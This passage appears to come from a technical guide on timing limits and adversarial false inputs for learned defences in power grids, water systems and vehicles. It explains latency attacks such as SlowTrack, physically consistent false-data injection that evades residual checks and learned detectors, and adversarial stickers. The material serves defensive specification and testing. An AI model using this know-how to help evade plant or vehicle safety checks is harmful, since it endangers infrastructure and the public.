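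Variation in response time can cause harm even when every message arrives before its deadline. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) measures this variation as jitter, the longest response time minus the shortest. Jitter matters for line differential protection, in which relays at both ends of a line compare currents and trip if the currents differ. At 60 Hz, the current's phase advances by 21.6 degrees in a millisecond. If one relay compares its own reading with a remote one that is a millisecond older, a healthy line can appear to be losing 37% of its peak current. The relay can correct for a constant delay but not for one that changes unpredictably. Grossman gives a jitter limit of 250 microseconds for this use, or 750 for older devices.

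### Deadlines in each sector

Standards give time limits for many grid messages. For other tasks, an engineer often has to calculate the limit from the speeds, distances and volumes at the site.

When a power station trips, the remaining generators at first supply the missing energy from their own rotation. They slow down, and the grid's frequency falls. The initial rate is:

rate of change = power deficit × nominal frequency / (2 × inertia constant)

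The power deficit is a fraction of the generators' total rating. The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply that rating. For a 5% deficit, a 60 Hz grid and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.05 × 60 / (2 × 4) = 0.375 Hz a second. If the grid starts disconnecting customers automatically at 59.5 Hz, a controller has 1.3 seconds to prevent the disconnections.

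Solar panels do not rotate, so the inertia constant can drop when they replace conventional power stations. If it drops to 2 seconds, the available time halves to about 0.7 seconds. A controller that is fast enough on a winter evening may be too slow on a sunny afternoon, so the requirement has to specify the lowest inertia at which the controller may operate.

Pipes can need a much faster response than tanks. When a valve closes suddenly, the pressure there rises at once, and a pressure wave travels back along the pipe at roughly 1,000 metres a second. In a 2-kilometre main, the wave takes 4 seconds to reach the far end and return. If the valve closes faster than that, the wave returns too late to relieve the pressure. Stopping water that moves at 1.5 metres a second then adds about 15 bar, which could burst an old pipe. A high-pressure reading at the valve comes too late to prevent this,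 so the defence must limit the closing speed beforehand.

A car at 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h, travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 30² / (2 × 8) = 56 metres to stop. If it detects a stationary lorry 80 metres ahead, it has 24 metres to spare, or 0.8 seconds between the light reaching the camera and the brakes taking effect. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop. It would then hit the lorry even if its computer responded instantly, so it has to drive more slowly.

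A train at 300 km/h travels 8.3 metres in 100 milliseconds and needs about 3.5 kilometres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. A camera can hardly inspect that much track, so high-speed trains depend on signalling that keeps the line ahead clear. If the signalling leaves 300 metres more than the train needs to stop, the brakes have to take effect within 3.6 seconds of the command. Two aircraft flying head-on at 250 metres a second each, starting 10 kilometres apart, meet in 20 seconds.

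The table combines these calculations with published limits. Message limits cover only the communication part of the time budget, while the other limits cover the whole response unless otherwise noted.

| Sector | Task | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Trip message in the fastest class | Under 3 ms | IEC 61850 class TT6 |
| Grid | Most critical protection messages | 4 to 8 ms | IEC 61850-5, at 60 Hz |
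| Grid | Message for wide-area monitoring | 50 ms | Grossman |
| Grid | Clearing a short circuit | 100 ms, less 20 to 30% margin | Grossman |
| Grid | Message for automatic generation control | 500 ms | Grossman |
| Grid | Stopping a fall in frequency | 1.3 s | Calculated, 5% deficit |
| Water | Closing a valve on a 2 km main | At least 4 s | Calculated minimum closing time |
| Water | Stopping under-chlorinated water | 21 min | Invented waterworks |
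| Water | Preventing a tank overflow | 33 min | Calculated from the pump fault |
| Road | Processing a camera frame | 30 to 500 ms | Budgets used in research |
| Road | Braking for an obstacle at 80 m | 0.8 s | Calculated, dry road |
| Rail | Applying the brakes at 300 km/h | 3.6 s | Calculated, 300 m to spare |
| Air | Avoiding a head-on collision from 10 km | 20 s | Calculated, including the manoeuvre |

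Deadlines vary as much within a sector as between sectors. In a water system, a defence has seconds to respond to a problem in a main but half an hour for one in a tank. A falling grid frequency and a braking car allow about the same time. A requirement such as "fast enough for grid use" is too vague to be useful, because grid uses include both responding to falling frequency and producing ERCOT's forecasts, which update hourly.

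The message limits also restrict which data a defence can use. The relay manufacturer SEL cites the 3-millisecond class for trip signals. Its engineers Dolezilek and Kalra found worst-case delays of 3 to 4 milliseconds for the usual fast substation messages, but 20 milliseconds for synchrophasors, the time-stamped measurements that operators use to compare distant parts of a grid. A defence that waits for a synchrophasor before approving a trip would use most of the 25 milliseconds in the relay example.

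### Eight networks on a relay's deadline

Many studies of neural networks for the grid report accuracy on stored data but not how long the networks take to produce a result. Abukhousa, Zonouz and Meliopoulos (2026), in *Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification*, measured both for eight networks. Their reference point for speed was the one to two cycles within which protection often has to isolate a fault, which they put at 16 to 34 milliseconds.

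Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated a small grid with a solar inverter and a battery. Two measuring units recorded 14 currents and voltages 4,800 times a second, so a new sample arrived every 208 microseconds. The neural networks had to distinguish normal operation from 17 anomalies, including short circuits, attacks that rescaled current or voltage readings, and attacks on the GPS time signal. Each network used 50 consecutive samples, or about 10 milliseconds of data. On stored test data, their accuracy ranged from 94.3% to 99.7%.

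On a continuous stream, the raw predictions jumped rapidly between classes, which would cause false alarms in a relay. Abukhousa and colleagues therefore averaged the predicted probabilities over one cycle, or 80 samples, centred on the sample to be classified. Half of those samples come after the one being classified, so the system has to wait another 8.3 milliseconds. Averaging over a longer period would suppress more false alarms but delay fault detection.

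The system also has an abstention rule. It reports the class with the highest averaged probability if that probability is at least 0.6. Otherwise it reports −1, meaning that it has no confident answer, and if this continues it flags the event as unclassified. The averaging and the threshold slow down even a perfect network, because about 48 of the 80 samples must come from after the fault before the average reaches 0.6, and collecting them takes 10 milliseconds.

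The abstention rule worked on a fault outside the protected zone, a type missing from the training data. The classifier's confidence fell, and it abstained by outputting −1 instead of a label it had been trained on. This is encouraging, but it was only one event. Abstaining does not clear a fault, so the engineer has to set a time limit after which conventional protection operates without the classifier.

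The main results come from 100 runs of a stream with five anomalies. Classification time runs from the start of an anomaly to the first correctly labelled sample, and inference time is the average computing time for one prediction. The last column, which is not in the benchmark, is the sum of these two times and the 8.3-millisecond wait. The reported classification times appear to exclude that wait, since several are shorter than 8.3 milliseconds.

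| Network | Parameters | Classification (ms) | Mean inference (ms) | Sum with wait (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 157,394 | 3.4 | 57.2 | 69 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 279,826 | 12.6 | 58.3 | 79 |
| Temporal convolutional | 195,136 | 4.2 | 61.7 | 74 |
| Transformer | 36,434 | 6.3 | 67.8 | 82 |
| Convolutional and LSTM | 542,290 | 14.8 | 69.6 | 93 |
| One-dimensional convolutional | 285,842 | 8.5 | 70.2 | 87 |
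| Residual | 977,106 | 5.3 | 72.4 | 86 |
| Graph convolutional | 67,730 | 4.3 | 88.9 | 101 |

The classification times of 3 to 15 milliseconds do not show that the networks are fast enough for a relay, because they measure only how much of the disturbance had passed at the sample the network labelled correctly. With the wait and the computation included, the fastest network needs about 69 milliseconds, twice the two-cycle limit. The slowest uses the full 100 milliseconds that equipment can tolerate, and the breaker has still not begun to move.

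A live system would also fall behind. At 4.8 samples per millisecond, about 274 new samples arrive during one 57.2-millisecond inference, and the method requires a prediction for each. A computer that handled them one at a time would take over four and a half minutes to process one second of measurements. If it skipped to the newest sample each time, it would make only about 17 predictions a second and could no longer average 80 of them within a cycle. It could process many samples together, but the benchmark does not include timings for that.

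Some cases were also much slower than the averages. In the attack that rescaled current readings, both networks with LSTM layers took over 50 milliseconds to classify the change, although their averages were 13 and 15 milliseconds. The benchmark does not report worst-case inference times. Its figures for the LSTM are also inconsistent, because the accuracy of 93.4% is higher than the share of samples for which the network gave an answer, 89.4%, which is impossible under the stated definitions.

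These inference times probably reflect the software and hardware more than the networks. Abukhousa and colleagues used Google Colab, a cloud service for running code, with one processor core and a Tesla T4 GPU. The largest network has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the slowest takes only 1.6 times as long as the fastest. This suggests much of the time went on fixed overhead, such as starting each calculation, rather than on arithmetic.

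Oelhaf and colleagues measured about 7 microseconds per window for a small network, which is easily fast enough to keep up with a sample every 208 microseconds. Their figure excludes the rest of the relay, so it does not show that the whole chain is fast enough. Abukhousa and colleagues conclude that their system currently suits control and situational awareness better than primary protection. That is fair for the system they tested, but someone still has to time a network on relay hardware, from the fault until the breaker opens.

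### Attacks that slow a model down

An attacker can cause harm by making a model's answer late instead of wrong. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks. The attacker might influence what a camera captures, send false messages between vehicles, or tamper with the training data or the model's weights. Some of these attacks leave the answer unchanged, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may not detect them.

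The attacks are possible because some software does more work for some inputs. A car's perception system, for example, matches the objects in each camera frame with those in earlier frames. This takes longer when the system detects more objects, and false detections can stay in its memory after the attack has ended.

In simulation, an attack called SlowTrack slowed a camera perception system 28-fold on average, and the car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. In a test with real vehicles, false messages delayed the processing of shared sensor data by more than 3 seconds per frame, long enough for a car moving at 30 metres a second to travel 90 metres.

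A large slowdown in one step does not necessarily cause a missed deadline. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for steps that run one after another:

total slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

Here f is the step's normal share of the total time, and A is the factor by which the attack slows it. Suppose perception normally takes 50 milliseconds, the deadline is 100 milliseconds, and object matching accounts for 10% of the time. The attacker must slow matching by a factor of 11 to double the total time and reach the deadline. If matching accounts for half the time, a factor of three is enough. The engineer can increase the slowdown an attacker needs by leaving more spare time before the deadline or by reducing the vulnerable step's share of the total time.

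An independent test described by Gu and colleagues gives good reason to doubt the most alarming results. Four attacks on object detectors failed to transfer between versions or sizes of the model, and the testers concluded that such attacks could not exceed a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds if the affected step ran on a GPU. But they tested only one family of detectors, and SlowTrack affects a different step. The evidence also comes mostly from vehicles and language models, so we can infer little from it about how vulnerable a relay or waterworks is.

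The attacks make timing tests that use only ordinary inputs an unreliable basis for a requirement. An attacker who can influence how much work a model does can make it run slower than it ever does on normal traffic.

### Keeping the computing time within bounds

The most direct countermeasure is fixed computation, in which the model does the same amount of work for every input. A plain multilayer perceptron already does this, because each input passes through the same multiplications. *FALCON* also fixes the number of clock cycles by running the network on a programmable chip. The rest of the computer still caused occasional delays of up to twice the normal time, so fixed computation alone does not guarantee a constant response time.

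Where the amount of work has to vary, designers can cap it, but the cap must limit what enters the slow step. If a detector compares 20,000 candidate objects and then reports only the best 300, the limit of 300 bounds the work in the next step but does not speed up the comparison.

Gu and colleagues describe a defence called TrackShield that caps the number of objects entering the matching step and removes likely false ones. Under the SlowTrack attack, it cut matching time from 140 to 6 milliseconds and missed deadlines from 100% to 0.7%, but it did not restore tracking accuracy. When the researchers moved it to another system, an unprotected step before the cap still took almost 11 seconds. Caps can also discard real objects, so a cap that suits an empty motorway may cause the system to miss a pedestrian in a crowded street.

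Bounded queues stop old data from accumulating. Without a limit, a queue accepts every new measurement, and if the model is even slightly too slow, its answers fall further and further behind the process. With a queue that keeps only the newest measurement, the perceptron in the Georgia Tech benchmark would respond to a change within two inference times, or about 114 milliseconds at its average speed, but it would skip most of the data. Gu and colleagues cite a system in which buffers and similar limits forced a choice between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data.

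A watchdog timer, which the model's computer must reset after each valid output, handles the delays that remain. If the reset does not come in time, the watchdog switches control to the fallback, whether the cause is an attack, a crash or a busy processor. The watchdog should not depend on the processor it monitors, since the same overload could then delay both.

The watchdog's limit has to be shorter than the process safety time because the fallback also needs time to act. Suppose that, in the car with 0.8 seconds to spare, sensing and communication take 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to take effect. The watchdog must then expire within 0.5 seconds, less a margin. If the fallback is a driver who needs several seconds to look up and take the wheel, even a watchdog that expires immediately is too late.

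An attacker who cannot make the car crash may still be able to keep it stopped by repeatedly triggering the watchdog. Fixed computation and caps on incoming work make this harder, so a system with a watchdog should have them too. Gu and colleagues found no defence that had been shown to limit the effects of such an attack throughout a whole system. An assessor therefore needs a test that slows each step in turn and measures how long the brakes, valve or breaker take to act.

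## Deciding which false inputs are physically possible

A waterworks might require that its tank never overflows when an attacker falsifies the readings. Nobody can test that requirement until the engineer specifies which false readings the defence must withstand. A defence that copes with one falsified gauge may be useless when the attacker falsifies the readings from every instrument on the site.

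### Why "a small change to every input" fits badly

For image classifiers, a person should not notice the change to the input. Researchers usually write this condition as |z′ᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i, where zᵢ is the true value, z′ᵢ is the false one and ε is small.

For physical measurements, the small-change rule allows readings that no process could produce. *ConAML* (2020), an early study of attacks on learned models in cyber-physical systems, gives an example with two measurements that must satisfy 2x + y = 2. An attacker who raises x by 0.1 must therefore lower y by 0.2 to satisfy the equation. The small-change rule allows any pair in a square around the true one, but only the pairs on one line through that square satisfy the equation.

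A power grid has many such equations. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, trained neural networks to detect false data in 54 power measurements from a standard test grid. The grid has 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. In the paper's simplified model, all 54 measurements follow from the voltage angles at the buses. One angle is the reference, so only 13 can vary freely. Apart from measurement noise, the equations therefore rule out 41 of the 54 independent directions in which false readings could differ from true ones.

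The small-change rule also excludes some dangerous readings. A gauge that reads 1.5 metres too low is far outside any small ε, but once that offset exists, the reported level still rises and falls by the right amounts, so it agrees with the flow meters.

### A set for the water tank

Take the tank above the town again: 50 square metres of floor, a rim at 3.4 metres, a pump that delivers 100 cubic metres an hour and a town that draws 60. Suppose the controller holds the reported level at 3.0 metres, the town never draws more than 150 cubic metres an hour, and each flow meter is accurate to within 2. With h′ for the reported level and q′ for the reported flows, a sequence of false readings belongs to the set if it meets five conditions:

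- Access: any instrument that the attacker cannot reach still gives its true reading.
- Range: 0 ≤ h′ ≤ 3.4 metres.
- Rate of change: the reported level rises by at most 2 metres an hour (the pump running with no demand) and falls by at most 3 (full demand with the pump off).
- Water balance: |50 × dh′/dt − (q′in − q′out)| ≤ 4 cubic metres an hour, which allows for the errors of both meters.
- Persistence: the readings are false for at most T hours.

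Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write limits of this kind as g(x) ≤ b, where x is the list of inputs, g calculates one quantity for each limit, and b lists the largest values allowed. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the model's answer and meets every limit.

The time before the tank can overflow depends on the access and on the checks:

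| Instruments the attacker can falsify | Limits that the plant checks | Shortest time to overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Range and rate | 30 minutes |
| Level gauge | Range, rate and water balance | 2.5 hours |
| Level gauge and inflow meter | Range, rate and water balance | 30 minutes |

A level reading that stops rising passes the range and rate checks, so those checks add no time. The water balance check adds two hours. It lets the reported level drift from the metered flows by only 4 cubic metres an hour, and the meters may be wrong by another 4 in the same direction. The hidden error therefore grows by at most 8 / 50 = 0.16 metres an hour and takes at least 2.5 hours to reach the 0.4 metres left below the rim. If the attacker can also falsify the inflow reading, they can make the two false readings consistent, and the check adds no time.

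At this growth rate, the hidden error never exceeds 0.16 metres if a float switch or a person with a dipstick checks the true level every hour and the plant corrects any error at once. Without an independent reading, the error can grow without limit, because the meters' own errors also accumulate.

The intruder's access made the largest difference in the table, and defining it takes more than a list of sensors. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, point out that grid measurements pass through gateways, message brokers and protocol translators before reaching the software that uses them. The software can therefore receive a false reading even when the meter works correctly. If the tank's level gauge and inflow meter share a gateway, an intruder in that gateway can falsify both, so the engineer should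 use the last row of the table.

An attacker can send a physically impossible reading, so the engineer may leave such readings out of the set only if the plant has a check that rejects them in time.

### How much the physical limits help

In a task force report for the engineering association IEEE, Zografopoulos and colleagues compare the same attack, the fast gradient sign method, on an image classifier and on a learned detector of false grid data. The method comes from image research and shifts every input by an equally small amount in whichever direction most increases the model's error. For the images, they measure how similar the altered picture is to the original. For the grid, they measure the residual, the mismatch between the measurements and the values calculated from the power-flow equations.

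Stronger perturbations quickly raised the attack's success rate on images while hardly altering the pictures. On the grid, the success rate stayed low, and the residual rose steadily, crossing the operator's alarm threshold before the attack could succeed often. The task force plots these results but gives no success rates in its text, so the comparison is better evidence of a difference than of its size.

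The test also used an attack that ignores physics. In other simulations, attackers who accounted for physical limits have evaded both the residual check and the learned detector, though usually with a weaker effect on the grid.

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, measured how well a detector performs when every attack satisfies the simplified power-flow equations. They simulated 1,200 normal and 1,200 attacked states of the 14-bus grid and trained a random forest, a combination of decision trees, to tell them apart. Its score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.97 out of 1. When an automated search chose the attacks, the score fell to 0.33.

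In a version where some lines had no meters, the random forest detector caught only 26% of the attacks that the search selected. Retraining it on physically consistent attacks raised that to 53%. A neural network might do better or worse, but the equations alone did not protect this detector.

Hoque and colleagues also tested an attacker who could edit a detector's inputs freely, which lowered its score to 0.34. That is almost the same as 0.33, but the two scores do not show whether physics made a difference, because the tests used different data and different limits on the attacker. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns that success rates are not comparable across threat models, which are assumptions about what the attacker can do and wants to achieve.

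Attackers need to know more about the network to make false readings consistent with its physics. In the same simulations, attackers with partial knowledge of the network were the easiest to catch, because their false readings were large and inconsistent. Attacks that satisfied only the simplified equations also triggered an alarm based on the full alternating-current equations, until the attacker's knowledge of the network approached 50 to 100%. An engineer who uses the simplified equations to define the set of possible false inputs will therefore include some attacks that the operator's real software would catch.

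Limits on the rate of change help less against an attacker who alters the data slowly. Hoque and colleagues added a false shift to one bus's voltage angle that grew at each time step, and ran a test for departures from the recent trend. The test detected the attack in all 50 trials when the angle shifted by 0.1 degrees per step, in 60% at 0.05 degrees and in 10% at 0.02 degrees.

A missed attack does not necessarily cause harm, and two older studies examine the harm itself. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) searched for the false data that would most overload a power line in a 24-bus test grid. Overloads were much harder to cause when the false data could shift customers' reported demand only slightly, but some attacks still caused them. *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues,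 2017) calculated upper limits on the power that any of the attacks it considered could force through a chosen line, in a 118-bus test grid and a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid.

An upper limit of this kind is more useful in a specification than a detection rate. If the limit is below what the line can safely carry, no attack in the set can overload that line, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the limit is above that level, the engineer knows which line needs a better defence.

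Physical laws limit the threat from false inputs in power grids but do not remove it. The evidence comes from simulations, mostly of small test grids, and depends on equations that do not apply in the same form to water systems or vehicles.

### Where the equations are exact and where they are loose

The basic law of a grid is that the power entering a bus exactly equals the power leaving it. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) applies the full alternating-current equations at every bus when it constructs false data for its tests. A bus with no generator and no customers must show zero net power, and the total for a region must stay close to its original value. The false readings must also lie in one connected zone.

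The numbers in the equations are less certain than the equations themselves. A power line's resistance changes with its temperature, and the operator's record of which switches are closed may be out of date. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* sets its tolerances from the largest mismatch seen in normal operation. This is practical, but a single day of unusually large mismatches in the records would permanently widen the range of inputs treated as physically possible.

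The tolerance may also need a lower limit, because real meters are noisy and false data from a neural network can fit the equations too well. In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) detected such data by its unusually small mismatches, and their method still worked after the grid's layout changed. Checking specifically for small mismatches makes a large difference. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), three general anomaly detectors that examined the same mismatches caught at most 6% of the attacks, about the rate at which two of them flagged normal data.

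Conservation of mass is just as exact in water systems, but operators cannot measure every flow, because pipes leak and many connections have no meter that reports in real time. The measured balance is accurate for a single tank with two good meters, but for a whole district it may be off by a tenth or more on an ordinary day, which is enough for an attacker to hide a false reading.

Controller logic also limits which readings can occur together. If the program starts the pump whenever the level falls below two metres, a reading of 1.8 metres with the pump off contradicts the program. Nishad and colleagues describe such relationships between sensors and actuators as a separate layer for detecting anomalies, but the relationships hold only in normal operation. An operator who switches the pump to manual can break the rule without any attack, and an intruder who can rewrite the controller's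 program can change the rule.

Physical laws constrain water-quality readings even less. No conservation law closely links the raw-water measurements that K-water's dosing models use, such as acidity and cloudiness, and a storm can change several of them within an hour. The set of physically possible false inputs to a dosing model should therefore include almost any combination that the river has produced, along with some that it has not produced yet.

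For vehicles, the main concern is a physical object placed in the scene, such as a sticker on a road sign. Placing one requires no access to the car's network, so the access condition rules out few attackers. Researchers have used stickers to make a classifier misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, describes a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost any angle.

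Physical conditions, rather than a software check, limit these objects. A printed pattern reflects the light around it and can use only colours a printer can produce. According to *AdvScene* (2026), it must also keep working as the viewpoint, distance, lighting and sensor noise change. A car that starts 60 metres from a sign and approaches it at 30 metres a second will capture 40 frames of it at 20 frames a second. A pattern that fools the model in one of those frames may do no harm, so the requirement should state how many frames in a row the model may get wrong.

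These limits may rule out fewer false inputs than they seem to. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of detecting cars from the air, tested a printed pattern stuck to a car's roof. The print had a lower resolution than the digital version and did not glow like a screen, but it worked nearly as well. The undefended detector's confidence fell to 0.01, while a detector trained with the study's defence kept a confidence of 0.75.

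Digital tests are still a poor substitute for physical ones. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 altered ballot images, and the attacks that worked best in digital tests were not the most effective after printing. Ballots are flat and a scanner's light is constant, so the difference between digital and physical results could well be larger on a road.

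Geometry and motion constrain what a car's sensors can plausibly report. If an obstacle's reported position jumps 10 metres between frames 50 milliseconds apart, the obstacle would have to be moving at 200 metres a second. Disagreement between sensors can also indicate a false input, because a sticker on the back of a lorry may fool a camera but does not change the distance that a laser scanner measures. However, genuine inputs can fail both checks. Rain weakens laser returns, which can make sensors disagree, and a pedestrian can disappear behind a parked van from one frame to the next.

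A train's position is more constrained because it must be on the track, although wheel slip distorts odometer readings. An aircraft can be almost anywhere in three dimensions, but ground stations can check its reported position against the times its signal reaches each of them.

| Sector | Nearly exact | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Power balance at each bus | Line properties, switch records, customer demand |
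| Water | Balance of a metered tank | Leaks, unmetered use, water chemistry, manual operation |
| Road | Size, distance and speed of solid objects | Appearance, agreement between sensors, hidden objects |
| Rail | Position along a known track | Distance from wheel rotation |
| Air | Limits on speed and turning | Positions that aircraft report themselves |

### Drawing the set too wide or too narrow

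If the set of false inputs treated as possible is too wide, the operator may get more false alarms from a defence against attacks that cannot happen. Hoque and colleagues tested a defence against an attacker who could edit inputs freely. The defence adds random noise to the inputs many times and takes a majority vote of the results. It improved the detector's score under one such attack from 0.67 to 0.80, but 9.1% of normal readings then raised an alarm. Each reading covered half a second, so a control room would get a false alarm about every five or six seconds. If physics or the plant's layout rules out that attacker, the operator gets these false alarms without any added protection.

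A wide enough set of false inputs can make the requirement impossible to meet. If the attacker can falsify every instrument on the tank, a nearly full tank and a nearly empty one can produce identical readings. The pump should stop in the first case and run in the second, but no amount of training will enable a model to distinguish them. If such access is realistic, the plant needs an instrument that the attacker cannot reach; otherwise, the engineer should remove those inputs from the set.

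A set of false inputs that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the test results look good. Chen and colleagues hardened neural networks with four methods that are standard in image research, including adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. The hardened networks were 89 to 99% accurate on ordinary measurements and conventional false data from three test grids. They detected none of the attacks by someone who knew the hardened network and used false data that satisfied the power-flow equations. An assessor who saw only the accuracy figures would probably have approved the networks.

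Chen and colleagues' own defence uses a changing group of neural networks and alters the electrical properties of some power lines, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It detected over 99% of the attacks and raised the cost of generation by 0.1%. Altering the lines alone could reach the same rate, but it would take larger alterations that raise the cost by 1.6%. However, the attackers in these tests knew only the old grid settings and the old network, whereas the attackers who defeated the four standard methods knew the current network. The 99% rate therefore applies only to attackers with outdated knowledge, and a utility that relies on it has to show that its settings change faster than an intruder can learn them.

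Some sets of false inputs are too narrow because they include only altered numbers. An attacker can also block readings or replay old ones. Yesterday's readings satisfied the tank's water balance, so replaying all of them together passes that check. *LogiC-Diff* (2026) found that adversarial training worked well against false data injection but left much more room for improvement when readings were missing or replayed. Its own method cut the prediction error by about half in those two cases.

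The range of normal operation can also be too narrow. Chen and colleagues let the demand at each bus vary between 80% and 120% of a base value. On a public holiday, demand in an industrial district might drop to 60%, a level at which nobody has tested the detector. A mathematical proof about a model has the same limitation, since it covers only the inputs in the set.

An engineer can find out which assumption matters most by relaxing the conditions one at a time and recalculating the harm. For the tank, the time to overflow fell from 2.5 hours to 30 minutes when the attacker could also reach the inflow meter. Testers should therefore look for a path to that meter, such as a shared gateway or a maintenance laptop, before they refine the tolerance on the water balance. The engineer has to repeat the calculation when the plant adds a sensor or changes its network.

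Where the equations only loosely limit which false inputs are possible, it may be easier to use a defence that doesn't depend on those limits. The requirement for the chlorine cut-off had to hold even if an intruder altered every reading that the dosing model receives, which is the widest possible set of false inputs. The waterworks can meet this requirement because the cut-off has its own analyser, so false readings of the raw water cannot affect whether the outlet closes.

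## Checking measurements against physics during operation

Physical limits on false readings protect a plant only if its software compares the readings with one another. Grid operators have done this for decades, mainly to find broken meters. The comparison also catches many attacks, but some false readings pass it whatever alarm threshold the engineer sets.

### The residual test

The software estimates the state of the process from all the measurements, calculates what each meter should read in that state, and compares this with the actual reading. It raises an alarm if the differences, called residuals (unrelated to the chlorine residual), are too large.

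In the simplest version, the measurements depend linearly on the state:

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m measurements, x lists the n unknown quantities that describe the state, H describes how the measurements physically depend on the state, and e lists the meters' errors. The best estimate is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to accurate meters. The residual is r = z − Hx̂, and the alarm sounds when its overall size exceeds a threshold.

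Suppose a water main splits into two branches, with a meter on each branch and one on the main. The state is the two branch flows, which should add up to the flow in the main. The branch meters correctly read 60 and 40 cubic metres an hour, but the meter on the main reads 112 instead of 100. The best fit gives branch flows of 64 and 44 and a total of 108, so the residuals are −4, −4 and 4. The test detects a fault but can't locate it, because three meters and two unknowns leave only one spare reading.

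If each meter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the engineer adds up the squared residuals and divides by 2², which gives 12. Without a fault, the result exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time, but a test that runs every minute with that threshold would still produce about 14 false alarms a day. A threshold of 10.8 cuts them to one or two and still catches this fault.

### False readings that leave no trace

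Suppose an intruder raises the reading on one branch from 60 to 72 and the reading on the main from 100 to 112. The other branch still reads 40, and 72 plus 40 equals 112, so every residual is zero.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general case. If the attacker adds Hc to the measurements, where c is any change in the state, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

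z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old one. Lowering the threshold does not help, and neither does a neural network that examines only the residuals, because the attack leaves them unchanged. In simulations of a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one part of the estimated state. The attacker does need to know the grid's configuration and reach the right meters, which the paper itself calls strong requirements.

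The same algebra shows which meters to protect. Suppose the intruder cannot alter some of the meters, and let Hₚ be their rows of H. A hidden change must leave those readings unchanged, so Hₚc = 0. If the protected meters determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0, which means there is no attack. If they don't, at least two states produce the same protected readings, and an intruder who controls all the other meters can make them match the wrong state. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) shows that protecting such a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks in the linear model. The paper also considers verifying parts of the state independently.

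For the water main, protecting any two of the three meters is enough. The 14-bus test grid has 13 unknown angles, so the utility must protect at least 13 of its 54 measurements, chosen so that together they determine every angle. For the 300-bus grid, the minimum is 299, while an attacker needs 10 meters.

An assessor can test this requirement by deleting every reading the intruder could reach and checking whether the estimator can still solve for the state. If the utility protects exactly 13 meters and one breaks, the guarantee no longer holds, so the utility needs spares. A meter also doesn't count as protected if its readings pass through a gateway the intruder controls.

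Although 13 protected measurements determine the state, the other 41 average out meter errors and keep the estimate available during faults. They add little security against an intruder who can rewrite all 41. Protecting fewer than 13 still helps against weaker attackers. In *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), a detector that accounted for which sensors were secure increased the probability of detection by up to 30% over comparable methods, with the same false-alarm rate.

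### Small errors that add up

A test that judges each reading separately can miss a small but persistent error. Suppose the software reads the level gauge in the tank above the town, which has a floor of 50 square metres, once a minute and compares the change in level with the change predicted from the flow meters. In normal operation the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 millimetres. An alarm for any difference above 10 millimetres would then sound falsely about once every 11 days.

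If the inflow meter starts to read 15 cubic metres an hour too low, the level rises 5 millimetres a minute more than the software predicts. That is half the alarm limit, so the alarm goes off only when a random error makes up the other half, which takes about 44 minutes on average.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The sum S starts at zero. Each minute it grows by the size of the residual and shrinks by a fixed allowance δ, and the alarm sounds when S passes a threshold τ. The engineer sets δ a little above the usual size of the residual so that S keeps falling back to zero in normal operation. Here the usual size is 2 millimetres, so δ can be 3 millimetres. A threshold of about 13 millimetres gives roughly the same false-alarm rate as before. With the faulty meter, S grows by about 2 millimetres a minute, so the alarm sounds after about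 7 minutes instead of 44.

Raising τ from 13 to 17 millimetres reduces false alarms by a factor of more than ten and delays detection by only about two minutes. That delay is worth accepting for a tank, though perhaps not for a car. The calculation assumes that each minute's error is independent of the last, but a slightly miscalibrated flow meter pushes the residual in the same direction every time. Counting false alarms in real operating data is therefore more reliable than using the formula.

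CUSUM is slower than the single-reading test at detecting large errors. If the gauge freezes while the tank gains 40 cubic metres an hour, the residual jumps to 13 millimetres. The single-reading test will probably respond to the first such reading, while CUSUM needs two. Both tests need almost no computation, so a plant can run both.

### How much harm can stay hidden

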